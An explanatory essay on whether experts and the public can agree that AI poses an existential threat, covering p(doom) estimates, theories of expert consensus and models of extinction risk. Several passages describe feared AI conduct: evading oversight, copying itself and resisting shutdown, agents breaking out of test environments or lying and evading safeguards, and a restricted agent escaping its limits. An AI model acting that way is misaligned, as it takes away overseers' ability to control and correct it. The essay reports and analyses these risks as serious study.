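# Can experts and the public agree that AI is an existential threat, and what would justify that agreement?

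## What would have to be agreed, and by whom

An existential threat, or existential risk, is a danger of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates. Since 2023, several of the scientists behind modern artificial intelligence have argued that AI should be counted among them, while equally qualified scientists find the idea far-fetched. People in the field state their position as a "p(doom)", their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates range from effectively zero to more than 99%.

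The argument stayed mostly among specialists until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned and accused such companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Whether experts and the public could agree depends first on what claim they would be agreeing to.

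### How AI might cause an existential catastrophe

The most discussed route is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Engineers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet verify what goals a system has learned. The worry grows with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes the feared sequence, in which a system evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown, perhaps after helping to build stronger versions of itself faster than people can follow. Another route is misuse, since a person or a state could direct an obedient system to design a pathogen or cripple infrastructure. A slower route involves no attacker, only companies, armies and governments handing over one decision after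 another because machines decide faster and more cheaply, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Scribner adds that, as of September 2026, AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning and at hiding its actions before it could escape human control.

### Four claims in one sentence

"AI is an existential threat" can mean any of these:

1. An existential catastrophe caused by AI is possible.
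2. Its probability is too high to ignore.
3. It is likely, in the sense of more probable than not.
4. It is nearly certain.

Whoever accepts one of these has to accept the ones above it, but nothing obliges anyone to move down the list.

Yann LeCun grants that AI doom is conceivable but denies that it deserves much attention. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Elsewhere he has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

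Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, accepts the second claim but does not commit to the third. She signed a 2023 statement that treated extinction risk from AI as a priority on a level with nuclear war, but told Fortune (2026) only that the probability is "not zero". The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes a similar position, with more visible discomfort. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular estimate, but wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the problem because the stakes are so high.

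Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the second claim but rejects the third, putting the risk at 10% to 25%. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, is harder to place. He expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment methods, and that "most people could die" as a result. This is a conditional version of the third claim. Without that condition, he makes only the second claim. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term.

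The fourth claim has few defenders, but they are well known. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance of catastrophe at about 99%, and some sources report a higher figure. The table compares his estimate with others, most of them from the list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

| Person | Estimate | What the estimate is about |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% or more | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |
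| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | above 95% | Extinction after loss of control of superintelligence |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% (20% in 2021) | The same |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | An irreversibly ruined future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Disaster on the scale of civilisation, misuse included |
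| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction within about thirty years |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity |

The figures cover different outcomes, as the right-hand column shows, so the ranking loses much of its meaning. Hubinger's 10% is in one way more alarming than Amodei's 25%, because it concerns extinction alone and has a deadline. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces Amodei's full wording, which combines the risk of a model going wrong with the risk of people, organisations and states doing something terrible with it. Christiano's 46% covers every way in which humanity might wreck its future around the arrival of powerful AI. For a takeover by AI, Christiano's figure at the time was about 20%. One person's estimate can therefore be close to the third claim or far below it, depending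 on what "doom" means. The table also lists famous people rather than a sample of the field. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5%.

People disagree about dates and outcomes as much as about probabilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, thinks that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 and complains that nobody has carefully explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting control to killing everyone. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

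A yes-or-no question hides all these differences. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), five academics each answered the question in the title, and three said no. A "no" might reject the first claim or only the third. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put more specific statements to 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Those percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently do so by accepting the second claim and thinking that people make the fourth too often.

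### Knowing a risk without knowing the outcome

Agreement on any of the four claims would be worth more if the people who agreed knew the claim was true. Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief, meaning a true belief held for good reasons. Most philosophers think knowledge takes something more, because a justified belief can be true by luck, as when someone reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. On either view, "justified knowledge" is redundant because knowledge already requires justification, but the phrase is useful because it stresses reasons that other people can inspect. If one person predicts doom because their friends do, and another denies it because their salary depends on AI, one of them will be right, but neither knows whether doom will come, because neither has good reasons for their belief.

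Truth is the part of the definition that is hard to apply here. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by having them make precise predictions with deadlines, then waiting to see whether the predictions came true. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is an unsatisfactory method when the prediction is that everyone will die.

The second claim, however, is about a risk that exists now, and people can know a risk without knowing the outcome. Suppose someone puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and aims at a vase. An onlooker knows that the vase has a one-in-six chance of being hit. If the hammer falls on an empty chamber, the onlooker's belief was still true. Similarly, a century without an AI catastrophe would not prove that the risk in 2026 was negligible or that people were foolish to worry about it.

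Nobody knows the actual odds with AI. Hinton told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Inside an AI company, according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. An exact figure may be impossible to get, but the second claim, that the risk is too high, does not need one. An engineer who finds cracks of unknown depth in a bridge cannot say whether the chance of collapse this winter is 2% or 40%, but can still know that it is too high to let a school bus cross.

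A 10% estimate of the risk from AI would have to rest on findings that outsiders can check, because ignorance alone would justify the same estimate for any unprecedented disaster. The findings needed would be that companies are trying to build superintelligence, that they have no reliable way to control it, and that an uncontrolled one could do irreversible harm. Hubinger has conceded the second for Anthropic, writing that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. LeCun would give this little weight, since he blames recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments on bad engineering and calls them "totally preventable". Marcus would contest the third finding.

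Calling a risk "too high to ignore" also involves a value judgement. Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% is worth more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. By the same calculation, a reduction of one in a million is worth about eight thousand lives, and at some point a reasonable person will ask whether the precaution works and what it would require giving up. Two people with the same p(doom) could disagree about that, but in practice people seem to disagree before they reach that question. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on a popular technology podcast, and finds that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions and much less over morals. The analysis covers what people argued in public, which may not be why they hold their views. If it is roughly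 right, though, evidence could in principle narrow the gap.

### Consensus, unanimity, acceptance and common knowledge

Ten friends on a walk come to a river after heavy rain. Nine think it is too high to cross. They have a consensus, which means that a large majority of the group agrees on a stated claim, whether or not anyone dissents. Unanimity would require the tenth to agree as well. The tenth still thinks the crossing is safe but says, "Fine, let's treat it as too high." This is acceptance, a willingness to let a claim stand as the group's position without personally believing it. It is enough for all ten to go round by the bridge.

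If nobody speaks, each of the nine who privately judge the river too high may see the others lacing up their boots and conclude that they think it safe. All ten would then wade in despite the consensus. They lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. They would have it if one person said "this is too high" out loud and the others nodded.

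Coxon complained that AI companies resemble the silent party at the river. The post said that executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. After Hubinger publicly agreed, outsiders knew that some insiders were afraid, and the insiders knew that outsiders knew. This made the fear common knowledge, but didn't show that it was correct.

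Hinton has done something close to accepting an estimate that differs from his own. In a 2024 remark that *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes, he put the risk at "more than 50 percent". The 10–20% that newspapers repeat is his estimate after allowing for the opinions of others. Anyone tallying expert opinion has to choose which estimate to use. The lower one already reflects other people's views, and agreement is weaker evidence when people have adjusted their views to each other's.

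### Who counts as an expert

Many researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, don't know the argument they are supposed to be judging, even though their knowledge of the systems makes them seem the natural authorities. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Much of the case for misalignment as a mortal danger rests on it. The respondents who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this to mean that better explanation would change minds, but it may equally mean that people who are already worried seek out the literature.

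AI safety researchers do know the argument, but they are a self-selected group, since people seldom enter the field unless they think the danger is real. LeCun says that many of them "usually have an agenda to push", though he runs an AI company, AMI Labs, so his own interests could also influence his views. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than their colleagues, but there were only ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

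Building AI and predicting its effects are different skills. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines* (2021) that relying only on AI researchers to forecast when transformative AI will arrive is like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. The relevant knowledge is spread across AI researchers, neuroscientists, economists, historians and philosophers, and no job or credential covers all of it. People with a proven record in forecasting have a claim to be included too, although they earned that record on questions whose outcomes they lived to see.

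Social scientists and historians approach the question differently. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) first ask whether AI will transform society at all. They argue that the two sides disagree about matters on which technical training confers little authority: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. They therefore want a wider notion of expertise. Marcus argues more bluntly that there is little reason to credit people at the AI companies with broad expertise about how the world works outside their technical field. Marcus also writes that "Doomers", the people who warn that AI will wipe out humanity, seem to know nothing about how war works, although they imagine a war between humans and machines.

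Fisher and Severini cite studies in which people without technical training had a poor grasp of how AI works and relied on cues from elites. Such people can defer to experts only if they can tell who the experts are, and different parts of the AI problem call for different experts. A machine-learning researcher is well placed to judge whether a system can copy itself, but no better placed than a historian to judge whether governments would respond in time.

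Gowers suggests judging expertise on AI risk by how far someone has followed the arguments, whatever their job title. The arguments come in layers: the objections that occur to everyone at first, the standard replies, and the replies to those replies. Gowers, a Fields medallist, admits that until recently his own doubts belonged to the first layer and would have made people who had studied the subject roll their eyes. By this standard he was a beginner, and some amateurs are further along than some professors of computer science.

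## When agreement among experts is a sign of knowledge

Even if everybody accepted the same list of experts, agreement among those experts would not prove that they knew anything. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report by leading geneticists on the biological effects of atomic radiation. It read as a consensus, but the geneticists disagreed deeply about how much radiation was safe. They hid this partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject, and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

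The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller, 2013) that outsiders with no other way to check a claim may infer that it is true from expert agreement when knowledge best explains that agreement. Similarly, someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese and a hole in the skirting board infers that there is a mouse, because nothing else explains the facts as well. Experts might also agree because of luck, a shared bias, misleading evidence, or motives unrelated to truth. Soviet biologists, for example, agreed with Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity when dissent could send them to the Gulag, so fear is enough to explain their agreement.

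### Miller's three conditions

Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus that meets three conditions, which he calls social calibration, apparent consilience of evidence and social diversity.

Social calibration means that the experts are agreeing about the same thing and accept the same standards of evidence. A 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo produced a consensus document on population policy, but each delegation could read its own meaning into key terms such as "reproductive rights". Experts can meet the condition and still disagree about a great deal, as physicists do when they accept the same equations and predictions of quantum mechanics but dispute what the theory implies about reality.

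Consilience means different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. If a pattern shows up under several types of microscope, it is probably in the sample and not a quirk of one instrument. Miller requires only apparent consilience, in which all the available evidence seems to fit and nobody is suppressing evidence that doesn't. Demanding more would be unrealistic, because scientists have no single accepted method for weighing different kinds of evidence, for example animal experiments and studies of human patients.

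He illustrates the need for social diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Several types of study support it, and they seem to share no dubious assumption. Then you learn that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. A trustworthy consensus would have to include researchers without such funding, and some non-smokers.

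The history of stomach ulcers shows how easily a large profession can go wrong without any conspiracy. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had published a paper that seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to look for a one-off cure when patients were taking patented antacids for years. These pressures were largely unrelated, but they all favored the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren received the Nobel Prize.

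A consensus can meet Miller's conditions to varying degrees. If it fails them, the claim may still be true and the experts may still have good reasons for it, but their agreement gives an outsider no reason to believe it. The outsider has to examine the experts' reasons instead.

The philosopher of science Helen Longino explains in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) why the make-up of the group matters. She treats objectivity as something communities achieve. A community must have places where members can publish criticism, and it must respond to that criticism, judge who is right by public standards, and listen to people for their arguments rather than their rank. She counts the absence of women or ethnic minorities as a flaw in the community's reasoning, even if nobody meant to exclude them, because it leaves fewer people who might notice a shared assumption. The historian Naomi Oreskes similarly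 argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that individual scientists are as fallible as anyone else, but that outsiders have reason to trust them because colleagues with different backgrounds try to find fault with each claim before the community accepts it.

### How strong the agreement must be

Oreskes also holds that scientific truths are "perishable", and that nobody can tell which of today's will last. Vickers (2022) disagrees in *What is future-proof science?* He argues that a claim is safe from reversal if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact without hedging, and if they form a large, international and diverse community. He says that no claim that met both criteria has ever been overturned. Later observations have confirmed some consensuses. For example, geologists agreed that continents drift before anyone had instruments that could detect the movement,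 as Vickers notes in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*.

The historical claim is hard to test because nobody polled stomach specialists in 1970. If they had been 96% sure about acid, they would be an exception to the claim, but a defender of the threshold can always suppose that they were only 90% sure. Polling scientists is also hard. When Vickers tried out a survey on colleagues, Coda Story reports, a question about the colour of grass started an argument over whether grass has a colour or only reflects light of certain wavelengths. The answers were nearly worthless because the colleagues lacked what Miller calls social calibration.

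A claim can also be true long before it reaches 95% agreement. According to a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Someone who waited for Vickers's threshold would have avoided the risk of error but accepted the claim decades late.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

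The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group's majority can be right far more often than its individual members. Suppose 101 judges vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, about 61 of them vote correctly. That number typically varies by about five, so it seldom falls as low as 50. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time.

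The theorem also implies that when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly better than chance. If that holds for a question about the future of AI, a vote among experts would add little or nothing.

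Independence is the other weak point. Suppose the judges went to the same schools and read the same newspaper, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. A common formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For 101 judges this gives 101 / 11, or about nine independent judges, whose majority is right about 73% of the time. Adding more judges like them barely helps, since even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

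The second step is an approximation, because the correlation alone does not determine how often the majority is right. If the judges vote independently in nine cases out of ten and all copy one judge in the tenth, the correlation is again 0.1, but the majority is now right about 94% of the time. So a little copying may make the majority much less reliable or only slightly less, depending on the pattern of copying. Nobody has measured that pattern among AI researchers, and there is no set of settled cases that would show how often each of them is right about extinction.

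Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, looks at the same problem from the position of someone listening to the judges. Suppose one expert, X, believes a claim, and another expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

A guru's devoted followers agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. The probability that they agree is 1 in both cases, so even a thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's word. Experts don't have to work in isolation for their agreement to count, though. If expert Y listens to expert X's reasons, looks for flaws that X overlooked and finds none, Y's agreement is evidence that X is right, because Y might have caught a mistake.

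Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not always true. If the followers compared several candidates and picked the guru with the best record, their choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable, even if they now repeat everything the guru says.

### Whether equally informed people should end up agreeing

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must arrive at the same probability estimate if they start from the same prior (the probability they assign before seeing any evidence), revise it by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates.

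Two people can reach agreement by sharing their probabilities without sharing their evidence. Suppose a bag holds either two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red, with equal chances. Ann draws a ball in private, sees that it is red and puts it back. Her probability that the bag is mostly red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Bob then privately draws a blue ball, and his probability falls to 1/3. They tell each other only these numbers. Each can work out which color the other drew, and both return to 1/2. If both had drawn red, each would have announced 2/3, inferred the other's color and moved up to 4/5.

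AI experts have shared their estimates with each other for years without converging. The common prior is the condition that fails most plainly. One person starts from the long record of technologies that frightened people and did not end the world, while another starts from what happened to other animals once a more intelligent species arrived. According to the post on Planned Obsolescence, people will probably never agree about such starting points, and the purpose of science is to pile up evidence until they no longer matter. That can take a lot of evidence. Suppose the sceptic starts at one in a thousand and the worrier at one in two, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The sceptic moves to 1% and the worrier to 91%. The sceptic would need evidence a thousand times stronger to reach 91%.

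Common knowledge is also missing, because published estimates refer to different outcomes and, if Coxon is right, company researchers choose their words for the press. And no one revises beliefs as precisely as Aumann's theorem assumes. The theorem is still useful in a dispute, because two sincere people who cannot agree can ask which of its conditions they fail to meet.

Philosophers debate what a person should do on learning that an "epistemic peer", someone equally informed and equally capable, disagrees. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, since neither has any reason to think the mistake is more likely to be the other's. This is the conciliatory position, and its strictest version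 gives both opinions equal weight. On the steadfast position, a person who has reasoned well may keep the original belief, because a peer's disagreement does not make that reasoning any worse. Thomas Kelly takes a middle view, which treats a peer's opinion as one more piece of evidence to weigh with the evidence that bears directly on the question.

Hinton and LeCun are about as close to peers as anyone in the field. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher, and they shared the Turing Award. Hinton is conciliatory in giving a lower estimate that allows for the opinions of others, while LeCun has not changed his view. But Adam Elga, who defends the equal weight view, points out that people in messy disputes seldom regard their opponents as peers, because they disagree about so many related questions. Someone who thinks LeCun is wrong about how fast AI will improve, whether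 companies can control it and what it will want has little reason to trust his conclusion about extinction, and LeCun could say the same about theirs.

Conciliation also makes published opinions less useful to outsiders, because it makes them less independent. Experts could avoid this by also publishing their original estimates, as Hinton did.

### When unanimity weakens the evidence

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates that when thirteen witnesses all pick the same man out of a police line-up, their agreement can be almost no evidence of his guilt. The calculation starts from even odds that the suspect is guilty. In experiments on memory, when the culprit was present, witnesses identified him about 52% of the time, and the paper estimates from the same research that they would pick a given innocent suspect about 13% of the time. It also assumes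 a 1% chance that something is wrong with the line-up, perhaps because the suspect is the only one with a beard. In that case, each witness picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. These assumptions give the following probabilities of guilt.

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

Memory is so unreliable that thirteen witnesses at a fair line-up would all identify a guilty man only about once in 5,000 times. A biased line-up would produce the same result about a quarter of the time. So although bias was unlikely to begin with, it becomes by far the best explanation when the witnesses are unanimous, and their testimony is then only weak evidence of guilt.

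Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, the high court, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and let the defendant go free if all of them found him guilty.

The effect depends on the witnesses being unreliable and on the bias being strong enough to hide the truth. Chemists all agree that water contains hydrogen, and that gives nobody a reason to suspect collusion. On a question as hard as the future of AI, though, perfect agreement among hundreds of experts should raise suspicion, and a large majority with a few stubborn critics would be more convincing.

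Requiring unanimity would also mean rejecting things that people really do know. Miller imagines 100 people who each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim. The chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. He therefore holds that there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a handful of scientists, led by the biologist Peter Duesberg, have denied it.

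Duesberg and Marshall both defied their professions, but only Marshall was right. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that a community should keep rival theories alive as long as each explains or predicts something the others can't. By that standard, dissent may last indefinitely without anyone being unreasonable. Other dissent is obstructive, especially when someone pays for it. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969, when the industry gained simply by making the science look unsettled. Outsiders can often tell the two kinds of dissent apart by how dissenters respond to criticism. Marshall produced new evidence, even making himself ill to get it, whereas an obstructive dissenter repeats an objection long after others have answered it.

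### How a layperson can choose whom to trust

Most people will never be able to judge the technical arguments about AI for themselves. Goldman thinks they can still have good reasons for trusting one expert over another, and suggests looking at five things: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and the number of other experts on each side.

Listeners who can't follow an expert's argument can still notice how the expert handles objections in a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to answer them, the first probably knows more. Fluency is poor evidence of knowledge, since lawyers coach witnesses to sound sure of themselves. It is easier to check whether experts have an interest in their conclusions. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations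 reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Track records may be the best guide, and Goldman explains how a beginner can check them. A statement that only experts can assess now may become obvious to everyone later. Few people today can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up. Some questions about AI have already changed in this way. Researchers used to argue about whether companies would connect AI agents to the internet and let them run unsupervised, and now everybody can see that they do. A person who predicted this deserves some credit, but foreseeing what companies would do is only part of foreseeing a catastrophe.

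Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives citizens a similar set of checks. They should ask whether a person has expertise in the relevant field, is honest, and behaves responsibly towards evidence, for example by submitting work to other experts and dropping claims those experts have refuted. They should then find out whether the people who pass these checks agree. Anderson applies this method to climate change and finds it easy for anyone with an ordinary education and web access.

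The last step fails for AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all have outstanding expertise, and a citizen who applies Anderson's checks carefully will find trustworthy people on both sides. The citizen can still use the checks to rule out some cranks and salesmen, but not to settle a question that the experts haven't settled.

### Miller's conditions in the case of AI

AI experts do not share standards for judging the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large survey because he thought many of its questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some researchers want experimental results before they take a danger seriously, while others think it irresponsible to ignore a good argument just because nobody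 has run the experiment. When an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, some may see an early sign of uncontrollable goals and others, like LeCun, a badly built test. Field found that many researchers barely know what instrumental convergence is, so some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the argument.

Consilience is stronger than it was, because theory and observation both suggest that AI systems will sometimes be misaligned. For years the case for danger was almost purely theoretical, but now, according to Planned Obsolescence, there are thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards to finish a task. The conclusion that misaligned AI could end humanity also depends on claims about power, speed and human response, and the evidence for those claims is mostly argument and analogy.

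The field still falls short on social diversity. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that the leading AI research conference organise a formal process for reaching consensus, since he finds that none exists. He concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry money and that industry people are prominent among its leaders and attendees, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because AI companies employ some of the people who warn of the danger as well as many who play it down. Commercial interest could therefore distort opinion in either direction. Critics of the companies suspect that claims about AI's immense power help sales, while people who fear AI suspect that companies benefit from reassuring the public. Safety researchers are a self-selected group, which limits their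 diversity too.

Experts did not reach the older consensus, that worrying about AI was silly, any more independently. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, writes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Aaronson) that around 2008 he "followed the lead" of most of his colleagues, who considered such worries comically premature. By Goldman's test, a researcher who dismissed the danger because everyone else did added nothing to the case for dismissing it. The same goes for a researcher who started to worry in 2023 because Hinton had.

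So no consensus that AI is, or is not, an existential threat comes close to meeting Miller's conditions. A narrower claim, such as that developers cannot yet reliably control what goals their systems acquire, has a better chance of meeting them, because researchers with opposite views of AI's future can test it with the same experiments.

### Whether disagreement shows that the field is immature

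The Roman physician Galen thought that philosophers' endless quarrels proved they lacked the knowledge mathematicians had, and Kant said much the same about metaphysics. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the idea to AI in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, published on *If Anyone Builds It*, the website for their book about superintelligence. They write that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree about how a machine works as much as AI experts do. They suggest that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have called global thermonuclear war a serious danger, whereas the three Turing laureates behind modern AI split two to one over the danger from AI.

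Yudkowsky and Soares admit that an immature field is normally a safe one. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, nobody could have built an atomic bomb, because building one requires understanding it in detail. AI is different because engineers can grow more powerful systems without knowing how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine that physicists had found a way to grow nuclear bombs, each bigger than the last. In this scenario, two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn that the radiation may kill distant civilians, while the rest call this ridiculous. Few people would find the disagreement reassuring or want the next bomb to go ahead.

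On the opposing reading, immaturity also counts against the people who raise the alarm. If nobody understands these systems, nobody is in a position to say that a superintelligent one would kill everyone, and Yudkowsky's 95% is as unfounded as LeCun's 0.01%. Planned Obsolescence, whose author is worried about AI, gives this view some support. It defends society's distinction between speculative and established claims, partly because governments that learned to act on speculation might start banning vaccines. But it also warns that such caution has a serious chance of getting people killed in the case of AI, because the technology changes faster than scientists can study it.

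AI researchers who disagree about extinction may also be disagreeing partly about how companies and governments will behave. Climate scientists understand the greenhouse effect very well and still differ about how much damage it will do by 2100, because that depends on politics, economics and future inventions. Better science of neural networks would not settle that part of the AI dispute, so the split among the laureates is weaker evidence of technical immaturity than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

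Their more modest claim survives the objection: disagreement is no evidence that things are fine, even if it doesn't prove their thesis. This would be true even if both sides were guessing. A passenger who hears the crew arguing about whether the plane has enough fuel doesn't know who is right, but has less reason to relax than before. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Bengio told Canadian members of parliament that researchers disagree about which future is coming. He therefore asked them to consider the whole range of scenarios, fund research that would narrow it, and guard against the worst ones in the meantime.

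## Arguments, models and laboratory tests of the threat itself

Testing the threat directly would settle the experts' dispute fastest, but it may be too dangerous, so researchers have to rely on formal models, step-by-step arguments and tests on weaker systems. As Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI*, nobody should run an experiment to find out whether AI would wipe out humanity unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. Even a cautious experiment may require building more powerful AI, which adds to the danger if there is one.

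### What a model of extinction must contain

Kovarik and colleagues use a story about a rocket to explain what a useful model needs. Alice has built a rocket and pointed it at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model that settles their disagreement can be crude, but it must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time. A model with a stationary Moon cannot test Bob's objection, however accurately it represents the fuel. Even a model with all three may not be good enough. If it leaves out the Moon's diameter, for example, it cannot be used to distinguish a hit from a near miss.

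A hypothesis called Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is the counterpart of Bob's prediction in the AI debate. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school paid for exam results, for instance, may teach its pupils little except how to pass exams. Under the extinction-level version, virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", would end in human extinction.

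The argument that AI is an existential threat has four steps. First, people cannot write down everything they value, so any goal they give an AI will be slightly wrong. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Third, people need those surroundings to stay alive. Fourth, restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent. A clever robot told to stay inside a chalk circle, for example, could talk a passer-by into acting for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

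Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They ask what a model must be like to test this argument, and arrive at five conditions:

1. The designer has at least tried to make the model resemble reality. Chess would be a poor choice for studying a medieval war.
2. The things people care about are not basic building blocks of the model. If the AI simply chooses between actions called "help" and "harm", the model assumes that someone has already solved the problem of defining them.
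3. The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything. A virtual conference venue fails, because its parts are inert.
4. Some outcomes represent human extinction. A racing game in which the boat can crash does not qualify.
5. The AI has some way round its restrictions, whether by using other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or exploiting facts that the designer did not know.

Each condition makes the model more complicated. The real world meets all five, but no team of experts could prove which strategy would be best for an AI there. Experts can do this for some forms of poker, but poker doesn't let players turn their surroundings into resources. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to test the argument will be too complicated for such proofs, while experiments may require dangerous AI. In that case, we couldn't use current science to determine whether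 the risk of extinction is real.

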